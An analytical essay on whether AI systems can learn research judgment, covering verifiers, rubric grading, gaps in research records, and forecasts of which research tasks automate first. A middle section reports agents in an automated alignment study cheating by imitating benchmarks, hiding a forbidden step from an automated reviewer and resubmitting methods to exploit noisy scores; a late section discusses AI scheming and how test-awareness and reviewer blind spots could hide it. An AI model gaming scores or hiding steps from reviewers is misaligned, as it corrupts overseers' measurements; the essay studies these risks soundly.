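Mathematics and code have the best verifiers, and progress there has been fast. In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned a gold-medal score of 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Wing VC's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*.

Anthropic tests each new model on a task that meets all five of Wei's conditions. The model is given code that trains a small AI system and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast, though this doesn't show how far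 a person could get in a month.

Some of the success on tasks like this may come from searching for a good answer rather than from a learned skill. A verifier can help even if the model's parameters never change, because the model can write many drafts and the verifier can pick the best. If one draft in a hundred is good, 300 drafts give a 95% chance of including at least one good one, and the verifier will find it without anyone having to read all 300. Wei describes AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has improved several mathematical results, as a very clever form of guess-and-check.

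A research project that Anthropic published in April 2026 had the same advantage. The project studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Each method was scored by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance (the floor) and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers (the ceiling). If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that reached 70% would recover half of the gap.

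Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. Agents built on Claude recovered 97% over a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other.

Anthropic cautions that the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size the company deploys, and that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The agents also had about ten times as many hours as two people working a normal week. The result is strong evidence that agents can do research when someone has defined a numerical measure of success. The poor transfer suggests that some of the 97% came from fitting the particular set-up where it was measured.

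### Automated alignment researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), took more precautions against this. They studied ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). For each one, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small model. Each agent repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and got a score, for up to 48 hours in total.

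Three to five benchmarks measured each behaviour. A method's score on each benchmark was the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that it closed, and agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores. If a method closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average would be 60% but the geometric mean would be zero. Agents therefore had no incentive to fix one benchmark and ignore the others. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability, and kept one benchmark hidden from the agents.

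Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for exploiting flaws in a goal) of the distance. The top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours. The improvements largely held up in longer test conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The comparison with people is weaker. Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method for one of seven behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers couldn't see a score and try again, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also inflates the agents' result. If random variation typically moved a score by 3 points, the best of 150 equally good methods would score about 8 points too high. On three of the seven behaviours,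 no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

They also started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Chen and colleagues infer that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. That seems right for this kind of task, but the reason may be that methods can be scored so quickly. An agent that can test 150 methods can recover from a bad first choice within an hour, so a good first choice matters very little, though it might matter a lot if the agent had only three attempts.

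The researchers detected agents trying to cheat in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents built training data to imitate the benchmark, or hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. Others resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score through random variation. This works only because the scores are noisy, and it is a small example of how a system can exploit errors in a verifier.

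### From scored tasks to unscored ones

If skills learned with a verifier carry over to tasks without one, weak feedback is a much smaller obstacle. Training a model on mathematics and code could then also improve its legal arguments.

Ord doubts that this will happen much. DeepMind hoped its systems for Atari video games would apply what they learned in one game to others, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Its Go program was superhuman at Go but couldn't play tic-tac-toe. Ord thinks recent gains in reasoning look broad partly because companies chose to train on the topics that popular benchmarks cover. He expects further reinforcement learning to produce deep but narrow skills.

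Those older systems started with no knowledge, so they may be a poor guide to language models, which have already been trained on text about law and tic-tac-toe. But *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* similarly concludes that training a language model on one kind of task greatly improves its performance on that task and has little effect on its performance on others, or makes it slightly worse. The essay adds that pretraining doesn't generalise far either, and only seems to because the text covers so many subjects. If that is right, training on a much wider range of scored tasks might look equally general.

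In their August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues found that when agents worked with several benchmarks for the same behaviour, their methods also worked on a hidden one. Methods developed with just one benchmark didn't generalise. Breadth seems to help a lot, although the hidden benchmark was still a scored test of the same behaviour. Going from several tests of deception to another is a much smaller step than going from code to law.

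Anthropic provides the best evidence for wider transfer. On its employees' most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, Claude's success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. Another Claude model judged success from the record of each session. Many of these tasks have a checkable result, even when nobody specified it in advance. In Anthropic's example, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours. Claude could reproduce the crash and confirm that the fix worked.

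Readable code is a better test, because unit tests can't measure whether another engineer will understand a program. Many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though some disagreed. If they're right, a quality that unit tests can't measure improved along with the ones they can. But Anthropic doesn't say how it trained these models. The improvement could have come from skills learned on testable tasks, from more examples of good code or from graders that rewarded readability directly.

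The same uncertainty affects Karpathy's claim that models do very well at skills inside the training mix and struggle outside it. Dubach's summary gives the example of the jump in chess ability between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which depended on what the developer chose to train the model on. If that was a large collection of recorded games, the example supports the data explanation more than the feedback explanation. To settle the question, a developer would have to train a model only on checkable tasks, publish the list of tasks, and have experts compare the model's legal or strategic work from before and after that training without knowing which was which.

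### Graders and rubrics

Developers can also try to build a verifier where none exists. They usually have another model grade each attempt, often with a rubric, which is a written list of what a good answer should contain. A rubric for a medical answer might give points for asking about allergies and deduct points for recommending the wrong dose. Wei recommends this kind of advance work, in which experts write the rubric once and a model can then apply it to thousands of attempts.

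Training with rubrics is expensive, however. Each skill takes at least hundreds of experts to write rubrics, produce examples and explain their reasoning, according to *The sample efficiency black hole*, and the companies that supply this work earn billions of dollars a year. The fact that so many customers pay for it suggests that the resulting scores are useful, but also that the skills don't carry over very well. A model that learned one office task from a rubric and could then do the others wouldn't need new experts for each.

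Model graders were good enough to be useful in the August 2026 study. Some of its benchmarks used a model to grade free-form answers, and agents that raised scores on these and other benchmarks generally produced models that also behaved better in the longer test conversations. But a model also ran and graded those conversations, so a mistake both graders made could have gone unnoticed.

A grader's scores are hard to interpret once a system selects for them, as one of the study's side experiments shows. Chen and colleagues ran two extra agents that could use a method only if a model judged it sufficiently novel. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41. Filtering for judged novelty is bound to raise it, so the higher scores don't establish that experts would find the methods more original.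 The filtered methods also sometimes performed better, which is more persuasive because the benchmarks measured performance separately.

Silver and Sutton's objection to prejudgement also applies to rubrics. A rubric contains what experts already believe makes an answer good, so it can bring a model up to their standard more easily than past it. If the experts are wrong about something, the model will learn the mistake, and more training will lead it to make that mistake more consistently.

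One way to find such mistakes is to compare a grader's verdicts with what happened later. Anthropic did this with a Claude model that reviews proposed changes to its code. Run on past changes, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai before they reached users. The engineers who wrote the code had missed all of them, so the reviewer adds something. But Anthropic doesn't give its rate of false alarms, which is needed to judge the result because a reviewer that objected to every change would have caught every bug.

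## Why research judgment is hard to learn from records and results

Anthropic could check its code reviewer against past incidents because a serious bug eventually breaks something. But a researcher who chooses a poor project just publishes a weaker paper, or none, and nobody finds out what a better choice would have produced. Anyone learning research judgment, whether a person or a model, has to learn it from records of other people's research and from the results of their own decisions, and both have large gaps.

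### What papers leave out

Papers are the most plentiful records of research. In *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (1964), the biologist Peter Medawar answered yes, meaning that a paper "misrepresents the processes of thought" behind the work, not that scientists fake data. The results come first and their interpretation only afterwards, as if the scientist had expected nothing in particular. Medawar said that scientists actually start with a guess, and that the guess determines which observations seem relevant and which experiments they run. Howitt and Wilson (2014) explain in *Revisiting “Is the scientific paper a fraud?”* that his main concern was that the format leaves authors no room to discuss the thinking that led to the experiments.

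The public record also leaves out whole lines of work. According to *Visible, Trackable, Forkable* (2026), only the finished paper becomes public, while failed experiments and abandoned approaches stay in notebooks that nobody outside the group will see. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives examples from research on solid electrolytes, a type of battery material. People in the field know which recipes keep producing unwanted by-products, which measurements reflect the shape of the sample more than the material, and which families of materials several groups have tested and quietly dropped. A newcomer who has only the papers could spend a year on one of those families.

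Missing failures can also make a worse strategy look better. Suppose 2,000 teams try strategy A, which works 30% of the time, and 1,000 teams try strategy B, which works 40% of the time. If they publish only their successes, the literature will contain 600 papers on A and 400 on B. Someone who learns from these papers will see more successes for A, but not the 1,400 failures of A and 600 failures of B that would show B works more often. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) warns that a literature like this "under-teaches falsification" to the AI systems that learn from it.

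Researchers had a sensible reason for not publishing their failures. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that finding somebody else's failed experiment used to take more work than repeating it. Language models can now search through large numbers of failed experiments with little effort, but researchers still get little credit for writing them up.

Papers leave out details even about work that succeeded. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 machine-learning papers for which experts had listed 8,921 requirements for reproducing the results. The papers fully specified only 45.4% of these requirements. About a quarter of the gaps were missing settings, such as how fast a model should learn.

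Such details are mainly about how to run an experiment, and the decision whether to run it probably leaves even less text. Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers for *Automation of AI R&D*, and six of them stressed that planning and forming hypotheses are extremely important. Their descriptions also suggested that this work takes less time than the coding and debugging that follow. A decision made in an afternoon can determine six months of a team's work, and the paper will mostly describe that work.

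Models can still learn something from papers about which ideas work. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system that includes a model trained on 6,000 pairs of past ideas. The system picked the better idea 63.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also reports success with this kind of training, using public leaderboard results. But a model trained on published comparisons learns about ideas that somebody thought worth testing and reporting, and much less about the projects that researchers were right to avoid.

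### Tacit knowledge

Papers omit some knowledge that would take one line to write down, and some that is tacit, meaning a person uses it but cannot fully put it into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." His example was driving, which nobody can learn just by studying the theory of how a car works.

In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor used Polanyi's idea to explain why programmers struggled to automate work that people do by feel: they couldn't spell out its steps. Such work includes cleaning a room, solving unfamiliar problems and persuading people. Autor therefore groups some manual work with some abstract work as hard to automate, whereas Moravec's comparison separates them. Research judgment belongs in Autor's group.

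Machine learning has since made tacit knowledge less of an obstacle. Nobody can state the rules for recognising a cat, but a network can learn to do it from labelled photographs. A useful training example of research judgment would describe what a researcher knew at the time, which options she considered, which one she chose and how it turned out. But a paper usually gives only the chosen option and a favourable result.

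Asking researchers afterwards how they reasoned doesn't fill the gaps in the record very well. For *How scientists think*, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories, recording their weekly meetings and interviewing the scientists before and after them. The meetings gave him a much more accurate picture of the scientists' thinking than interviews, lab books or papers did. The scientists often couldn't remember the steps by which they had developed an idea.

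Dunbar was taping a meeting when a scientist made a discovery in it. This suggests that some of what looks like tacit knowledge can be put into words. Researchers say it aloud to each other and then forget it. A model could learn from recordings of such meetings, though laboratories would have to agree to make them and would probably want to keep many private.

### How people acquire research taste

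New researchers, even talented ones, usually lack research judgment. They develop it by making decisions and seeing what happens. Choosing a problem is the most visible of these decisions, but a researcher also has to judge whether a strange result is an important clue or a bug, whether an experiment will distinguish between two explanations, and when to stop.

Feedback on research decisions comes at different speeds. Someone who suspects a bug may find out within minutes, and an experiment may take hours or days. It can take months to learn whether a research idea was good, and years to learn whether a research direction was. People therefore tend to become good at designing experiments well before they become good at choosing projects.

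The result of a research decision may be months away, but a mentor can judge the decision immediately. In machine-learning terms, the mentor supplies a label. Suppose a student has to choose between two experiments. Before she asks her mentor, she writes down which one she expects him to prefer and why. If he prefers the other, she restates his argument in her own words until he agrees that she has understood it. She then knows his answer and what he noticed that she hadn't.

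The mentor's label can be wrong because it is what Silver and Sutton call a prejudgement, made without seeing the result. A student who learns only to predict her mentor will therefore also learn his mistakes.

Written predictions help a researcher learn from decisions that eventually get a result. Before a project starts, she notes how likely it is to work and what might go wrong. When it ends, she asks whether the outcome came from luck, execution or the original choice. Without the note, she could easily persuade herself that she had expected the result. Such predictions are useful partly because people often become confident in their research judgment long before it becomes reliable. The same exercise works with papers, if she reads the question and the method and predicts the result before reading it.

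All of these habits help researchers learn more from a project than whether it succeeded or failed. A project that failed because the dataset was too small has a different lesson from one that failed because the idea was wrong.

### A sense of what an experiment is worth

We can define research taste more precisely as a learned sense of which experiments will be informative. How much a researcher discovers then depends on how many experiments she runs, how much she learns from each, and how well she chooses them, and taste mainly affects the last of these.

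Take the researcher who has spent four months on a new way of training image classifiers and must decide whether to spend three more. Suppose success would be worth 12 months of her work, and she puts the chance of success at 30%. If she simply continues, her average gain is

0.3 × 12 − 3 = 0.6 months.

Now suppose a test that takes a week, or about 0.25 months, would reliably tell her whether the method works. She would spend the three months only if it did, so her average gain would be

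0.3 × (12 − 3) − 0.25 = 2.45 months.

The test is clearly worth a week. But if she had put the chance of success at 95%, she would expect to gain 8.4 months by continuing and 8.3 by testing first, so the test would waste a little time.

The arithmetic is easy once she has the 30%, but she has to get that number from experience with similar methods. Most of this experience applies only to her own field. A good sense of which experiments will work in chemistry is little help in judging which conjectures in geometry are promising. Her experience can also go out of date, especially in a field that changes as fast as AI.

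Careful reasoning can partly make up for weak taste, because someone with plenty of time can think through what each experiment might show. But it can't replace the experiments. If nobody knows how a new material behaves, even an excellent reasoner has to test it or rely on a very good simulation.

### How long it takes to compare two strategies

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two strategies for choosing projects is better. One leads to success 30% of the time and the other 40%. She wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and she wants no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm if the strategies are equally good. The usual approximation for the number of projects she needs under each strategy is

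n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 353.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% requirements. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and 0.1 is the difference between the success rates. She needs 706 projects altogether, which would take one researcher 353 years at two projects a year. If she could run one test a minute, she would have the same evidence in about 12 hours.

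This assumes that everybody can tell whether a project succeeded. Suppose that 30% of the verdicts are wrong, in both directions and at random. A strategy that succeeds 30% of the time will then seem to succeed 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time, and the better strategy, which succeeds 40% of the time, will seem to succeed 46% of the time. The gap has shrunk from 10 points to 4, and because the formula divides by the square of the gap, she now needs about 2,400 projects under each strategy.

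The 30% figure is only an assumption, but researchers disagree a good deal about the merits of each other's proposals, and an apparent success may come from luck or an undetected bug.

| Success rates compared | Projects in total | One researcher, two projects a year | 1,000 researchers, two projects a year each | One test a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 40% | 706 | 353 years | 6 months | 12 hours |
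| 30% and 40%, with 30% of verdicts wrong | 4,800 | 2,400 years | 2.5 years | 80 hours |
| 20% and 50% | 72 | 36 years | 6 months | 72 minutes |

The 5% requirement is stricter than a working researcher needs, since she only has to pick one strategy. If she goes with whichever has done better so far, she would still need about 32 projects under each strategy, or 32 years of work, to have an 80% chance of picking the better one.

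Experienced researchers generally make better choices than beginners. Few of them have finished hundreds of projects of their own, so they can't have learned this mainly by counting successes. They must learn much more from each project, through the kind of review described above, or learn from mentors and from understanding why methods work. A model that received only a pass or fail at the end of each project would lack most of what people learn from.

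The column for 1,000 researchers shows that if they pooled their experience and the verdicts were accurate, a single six-month round of projects would be enough. AI systems have an advantage in pooling, because many copies of a model can work at the same time and training can combine their experience. People mostly have to pass on theirs by talking and writing.

Even with pooled data, a strategy may look better only because stronger teams prefer it. Verdicts can also be biased. If reviewers overrate fashionable methods, adding more projects will just make the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

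### Records that already exist

The claim that research judgment leaves few records is true of published papers but less true of everything researchers write.

| Record | What it adds to papers | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory notebooks | Failed experiments and the order of the work | Many of the reasons, and usually public access |
| Code histories | Methods that a team tried and dropped | Ideas that nobody coded |
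| Peer reviews | Written reasons for a verdict | Whether the verdict was right |
| Grant files | Proposals that funders rejected | What the rejected projects would have produced |
| Logs of work with AI agents | Instructions, suggestions and dead ends | Thinking and discussion that nobody typed |

Code histories are the easiest of these to collect. Many research teams use Git, software that stores each set of changes to a program with the date. For *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (2026), Gong, Gu and colleagues started with about 15,000 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They looked for histories that began at least 30 days before the paper came out and contained enough changes to show how the project had developed. Only 599 papers, or about 4%, yielded a usable sequence of decisions.

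A language model grouped the changes in those histories into 13,271 decisions, such as replacing one component of a method or adding an experiment. The teams kept about 76% of these to the end, replaced 12%, and dropped 11.5% without a clear replacement, so the histories do record some failures that a paper would probably omit.

Gong and colleagues then tested whether a model learns more from these histories than from papers. They had one model write general research advice based on 19 projects. A second model used the advice to predict what teams on 134 other projects would do next, given only their first one, two or three decisions. A third model scored each prediction from 0 to 4 on whether it matched the part of the project the team changed and how they changed it.

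The average score was 1.33 both with no advice and with advice based only on the finished papers. It rose to 1.62 with advice based on the code histories, but only to 1.35 when the researchers shuffled the order of the decisions before the model wrote its advice. The order in which people try things seems to contain information that the finished papers lack.

However, the score measures how closely a prediction matches the team's choice, not whether the choice was good, so a model that suggested a better experiment would lose points. The collection also starts from papers that NeurIPS accepted, so it includes ideas abandoned within successful projects but no projects that failed completely, which a learner would most need to judge which projects to avoid.

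Logs of work with AI agents could be a much richer record. Liu and colleagues point out that when a researcher works with an agent throughout a project, much of the discussion already exists as text. They built a tool that runs in the background and sorts these conversations into decisions, experiments and dead ends. They think earlier efforts, such as journals for negative results, failed because they gave researchers extra work with no reward, whereas this tool adds no work.

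Every time the researcher accepts, rejects or revises a suggestion, the log records her judgment and the situation in which she made it. This is probably the closest research comes to a labelled photograph. But she may type "try something else" without giving a reason, and her decision may turn out to be wrong.

Liu and colleagues gave agents more complete records, which included failures as well as working code with full specifications. Agents with these records reproduced published results 64% of the time, up from 57%. On five open-ended tasks, records of earlier failures sped agents up but sometimes kept a capable agent from trying anything very different. An attempt may fail because the idea was bad or only because someone carried it out badly, and a learner that can't tell which may give up on good ideas too early.

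### Fast decisions and slow ones

The scarcity claim fits some parts of research judgment poorly. An AI researcher can often find out within hours whether a bug caused a surprising result, whether an effect appears again in a second run, or which of several settings works best. An agent can also find out by running its own experiments, as the agents in Chen and colleagues' study did.

Fast results don't necessarily give fast feedback on judgment, though. An experiment can show in ten minutes that a method improved slightly, but not whether the researcher would have learned more from a different experiment. Somebody has to run the other experiment to find out. This is practical when each experiment takes little time and compute, so machines can probably learn from their own attempts which small experiments to choose.

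It is easier to learn which results to trust in some fields than in others. Someone can repeat a computer experiment in a day, but repeating a long clinical trial takes years and a great deal of money.

The scarcity claim best fits decisions to start or abandon a project. Each researcher makes few of these decisions, the results come late, and people dispute them. Pooling records would provide more examples, but no record can show what an abandoned project would have produced if the researcher had continued. Somebody would have to create that evidence, for example by picking one in ten abandoned projects at random and having AI agents continue them. This would show how often researchers give up too early, and it may soon be affordable for research that needs only a computer.

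Judging whether a finding is important is even harder. Its importance often depends on what other people manage to do with it over the following years, so running more experiments on the finding itself won't settle the question much sooner.

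## What each explanation predicts for research judgment

Missing records and slow results would matter less if research judgment were easy for machines. The evolutionary explanation implies that it should be fairly easy. The data and feedback explanations imply that machines will lag at it, but they differ on how the lag will end.

### A recent skill

Erdil makes the evolutionary prediction in his December 2024 essay. Research is a very recent activity, and skill at it probably did little to help our ancestors survive or have children. People also report large gaps between typical researchers and the best ones, which he takes as a sign that evolution has done little to improve the skill. He therefore expects machines to automate the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research, before they replace car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

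Erdil calls the lack of abundant, high-quality data "the only roadblock". He thinks developers can probably get around it by paying people to produce examples and by having machines generate more. His forecast combines the evolutionary and data explanations. Software engineering and research are both recent skills, so the evolutionary explanation doesn't predict which machines will master first. But Erdil says engineering has far more training data, because there are many more engineers and they post so much code on sites such as GitHub.

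His forecast for senior management shows how much the data could matter. He thinks people are particularly bad at managing large organisations and differ enormously in how well they do it, so the evolutionary explanation alone would predict that AI masters management early too. But he expects an especially severe shortage of data, along with social and legal reasons to keep people in charge, so he predicts that AI will make managers more productive without replacing them. Choosing research projects is similar, since each person makes few big decisions and the results come late, so a shortage of data could hold AI back there as well.

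Erdil later narrowed the forecast. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, he and Matthew Barnett argue that most of a researcher's tasks depend on agency (pursuing a goal through many steps without help) and on keeping track of a long project, rather than on reasoning. They also argue that by the time machines can do a researcher's whole job, machines will be able to do most other jobs too.

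Luck may also explain part of the gap between researchers. Suppose 100 researchers with identical judgment each finish 20 projects, each with a 30% chance of success. They will average six successes, but the luckiest will probably have 11 or more, and her colleagues may well credit her with exceptional taste. Real differences in judgment surely exist too, but Erdil gives no figures for how large they are.

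Even if the gap is real, machines may not match the best researchers soon. On Epoch AI's podcast, Erdil estimates that chess programs needed a combined improvement in computing and software of about 100,000-fold to get from the level of a decent club player to that of a world champion. He also says that AI developers increased their computing about a billionfold in roughly ten years. At that pace, another 100,000-fold increase would take five or six years, but he doesn't expect the pace to last. Research judgment may have a narrower range than chess, but if the range is wide, machines could match a typical researcher years before they match the best.

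The evolutionary prediction would fail if robots could do a plumber's work in unfamiliar houses while machines trained on a large collection of research decisions were still worse than a typical researcher at choosing projects. Without that training, Erdil could attribute the lag to missing data.

### Waiting for common sense

The dependence objection reverses this prediction. In his essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan doubts that abstract reasoning is a separate skill that a machine can learn without common sense. Research judgment seems to require a lot of common sense. The researcher with the new way of training image classifiers may wonder whether the colleague who wrote part of the code tends to be careless, or whether anyone would bother to use a method that is so hard to set up. If machines have to understand people and practical situations to judge such things well, they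 will master research judgment after common sense, even though humans began doing research only recently.

Erdil describes a puzzle that shows the problem on a small scale. One of ten files contains a password worth $3, and opening a file costs $1. Finding the password costs $5.50 on average, so the best choice is not to open any files. Erdil said in early 2025 that language models usually started opening files anyway. The arithmetic is very easy for them, but they have to notice that they can decline to play. A researcher faces the same question when deciding whether an experiment is worth running.

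Erdil counts agency and common sense among the abilities that evolution has probably optimised heavily, since nearly everyone has them. So the evolutionary explanation predicts that machines will master research judgment early if it is mostly abstract reasoning, but late if it is mostly planning and common sense. A forecaster has to decide which it is before using the explanation, as with conversation.

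The dependence objection would fail if a system chose projects as well as good researchers do while making obvious mistakes in everyday situations. Finding common sense without good research judgment wouldn't refute it, since common sense could be necessary without being enough. Supporters would have to name their tests of common sense in advance. Erdil notes that models became much better at one popular kind of test, questions about what happens when someone moves objects around, without becoming as useful as people had expected.

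### Waiting for records

The data explanation predicts that machines' lag in research judgment will shrink as developers collect more records of research decisions, even if projects take just as long to produce results.

This explanation also predicts that models will be better at judging finished papers than at choosing the next project. A paper contains the question, method and result in one text, and reviewers have written many verdicts on papers. When a researcher chooses a project, nobody has fully described the situation or listed the options.

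Progress should also vary between fields, with AI research ahead of chemistry because AI researchers leave more usable records of their work. A company that keeps logs of its researchers' work could train a better judge of projects than a university using the same starting model. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, is in a worse position. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that the field is young, with few examples of good work and few experts who can give feedback.

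It would count against the data explanation if research judgment didn't improve after a large increase in suitable records, or if a system learned expert judgment without them. As with robots, somebody has to define "suitable" beforehand, as Erdil's example of the game *Pokémon Red* shows. Claude had read many walkthroughs of the game and could explain what to do next, but by his account it took about 72 hours to get out of one cave. A defender of the data explanation could reply that walkthroughs describe the right route and leave out what a lost player should do. For research, suitable records might have to cover abandoned projects as well as successful ones.

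### An order set by feedback

The feedback explanation predicts that machines will learn the parts of research in order of how quickly and reliably someone can score them. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate them.

In "number go up" research, people check whether a metric, such as a language model's error in predicting internet text, has improved. Normal science needs more interpretation, because people ask whether an experiment was informative or whether a hypothesis fits the data, but they can still settle many disagreements with further experiments. Carlsmith includes mathematics in this category because people are fairly good at checking proofs. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, people can evaluate work only by thinking and arguing about it.

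These categories depend on how people check the work, not on how much thought went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions.

If feedback is the main obstacle, machines should acquire good judgment first in metric-driven research, then in normal science, and last in conceptual research. An agent that chooses which setting to change can find out within an hour whether the metric improved. An agent that chooses experiments to explain a strange result has to wait longer, and the answer may be ambiguous. An agent that chooses between two definitions of a safe AI system may never get a result that shows which is better.

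This suggests that machines will master much of capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more powerful, relatively early, because it has many metrics and researchers can repeatedly train a model, test it and adjust the training. But Carlsmith notes that it also takes creativity and research taste. Even in this field, feedback on decisions about the largest training runs should be scarce, because a company can afford only a few such runs.

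The feedback explanation puts only part of alignment research behind capabilities research. Researchers can measure how often a model cheats or flatters its user and run experiments on why it does so. Carlsmith thinks this empirical work is about as easy to evaluate as biology or physics. It also has some advantages, since the experiments run at computer speed, researchers can inspect and change the inside of a model, and many experiments need less computing than those in capabilities research. The conceptual part comes last. It includes working out how a future system might become dangerous, defining what it means for a system to have goals, and deciding whether the evidence as a whole shows that a system is safe.

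It would count against the explanation if machines matched experts' judgment on conceptual questions before metric-driven ones. Carlsmith allows for something like this, since conceptual work doesn't have to wait for experiments. In 2025 he already considered the best models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates.

A more detailed list of tasks would help check the order. The AI researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 gave only a very coarse ranking: they expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research into more than 60 tasks and rates the current automation of each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. The list also divides tasks that need taste more finely, with entries such as deciding whether to scale up a training method. A forecaster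 could rank the tasks by speed of feedback now and see whether the ratings later rise in that order.

The ratings are subjective, though. Progress is also easiest for outsiders to measure on tasks with fast, reliable scores, so it could seem to follow the order that the feedback explanation predicts partly because improvement on other tasks is harder to see. Epoch AI warns forecasters against extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure.

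### Errors that reviewers miss

Weak feedback can slow learning, and it can also train a model to produce research that looks right but is wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that this could happen in alignment research even if no AI system deliberately sabotages it.

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people reliably get it right even if they can't say how. Bowkis and colleagues list deciding which research directions deserve more resources among the important hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, so their argument applies directly to research judgment.

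They imagine AI agents helping researchers estimate whether the next generation of agents is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. Researchers can't safely put a powerful system in a position to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does, so they have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much the results reveal about a real deployment. If training rewards agents for work that human reviewers approve, the remaining errors will tend to be those that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested.

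A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if each paper behind it is careful. Suppose ten papers all conclude that a system isn't scheming, and each had a 20% chance of missing scheming if it was there. If their errors were independent, all ten would miss a scheming system about once in 10 million cases. But suppose they all rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that misleads all ten. The chance that they all miss it is then at least 10%, roughly a million times higher. Bowkis and colleagues expect such shared errors to be more common when a few models with the same training do most of the research.

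Researchers in other fields also make errors of judgment, but they can usually correct them later. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. That error lasted for decades but did little harm. An overconfident safety assessment, however, could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

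If reviewers admired a model's conceptual research, that would not be enough to refute the feedback explanation, because training might only have taught the model what reviewers like. A fair test needs questions with independently established answers.

### Using checkable work to automate the rest

A year earlier, Carlsmith had argued that machines could automate empirical alignment research first, then do a huge amount of it to improve the evaluation of conceptual work. In one experiment he suggests, developers would keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists from other specialities would then try to reproduce those results with the model's help, using different methods of checking its work. In another, researchers would plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which methods helped people find them.

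He also suggests studying how skills carry over from easy problems to hard ones. If people can check physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success there would be some evidence that the model could also be trusted at level 3.

Bowkis and colleagues agree that such research is worth doing and propose similar experiments, but they doubt that current methods are enough. They consider training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design better ones. But if those tests don't measure honesty well, the agent may learn only what they do measure. Dividing a hard question into easier ones also has limits, because some of the smaller questions will still need difficult judgments and existing methods have no good way to combine answers whose errors are related.

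The disagreement is mainly about how much success on checkable questions reveals about uncheckable ones. Carlsmith's standard is lower than it may seem, because he wants machines to match the best human researchers and doesn't expect people to verify every conclusion. He also concedes that his experiments are harder to run in fields like philosophy, which have fewer known answers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen et al., 2026) reports that agents did well on measurable alignment problems, but cautions that these results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

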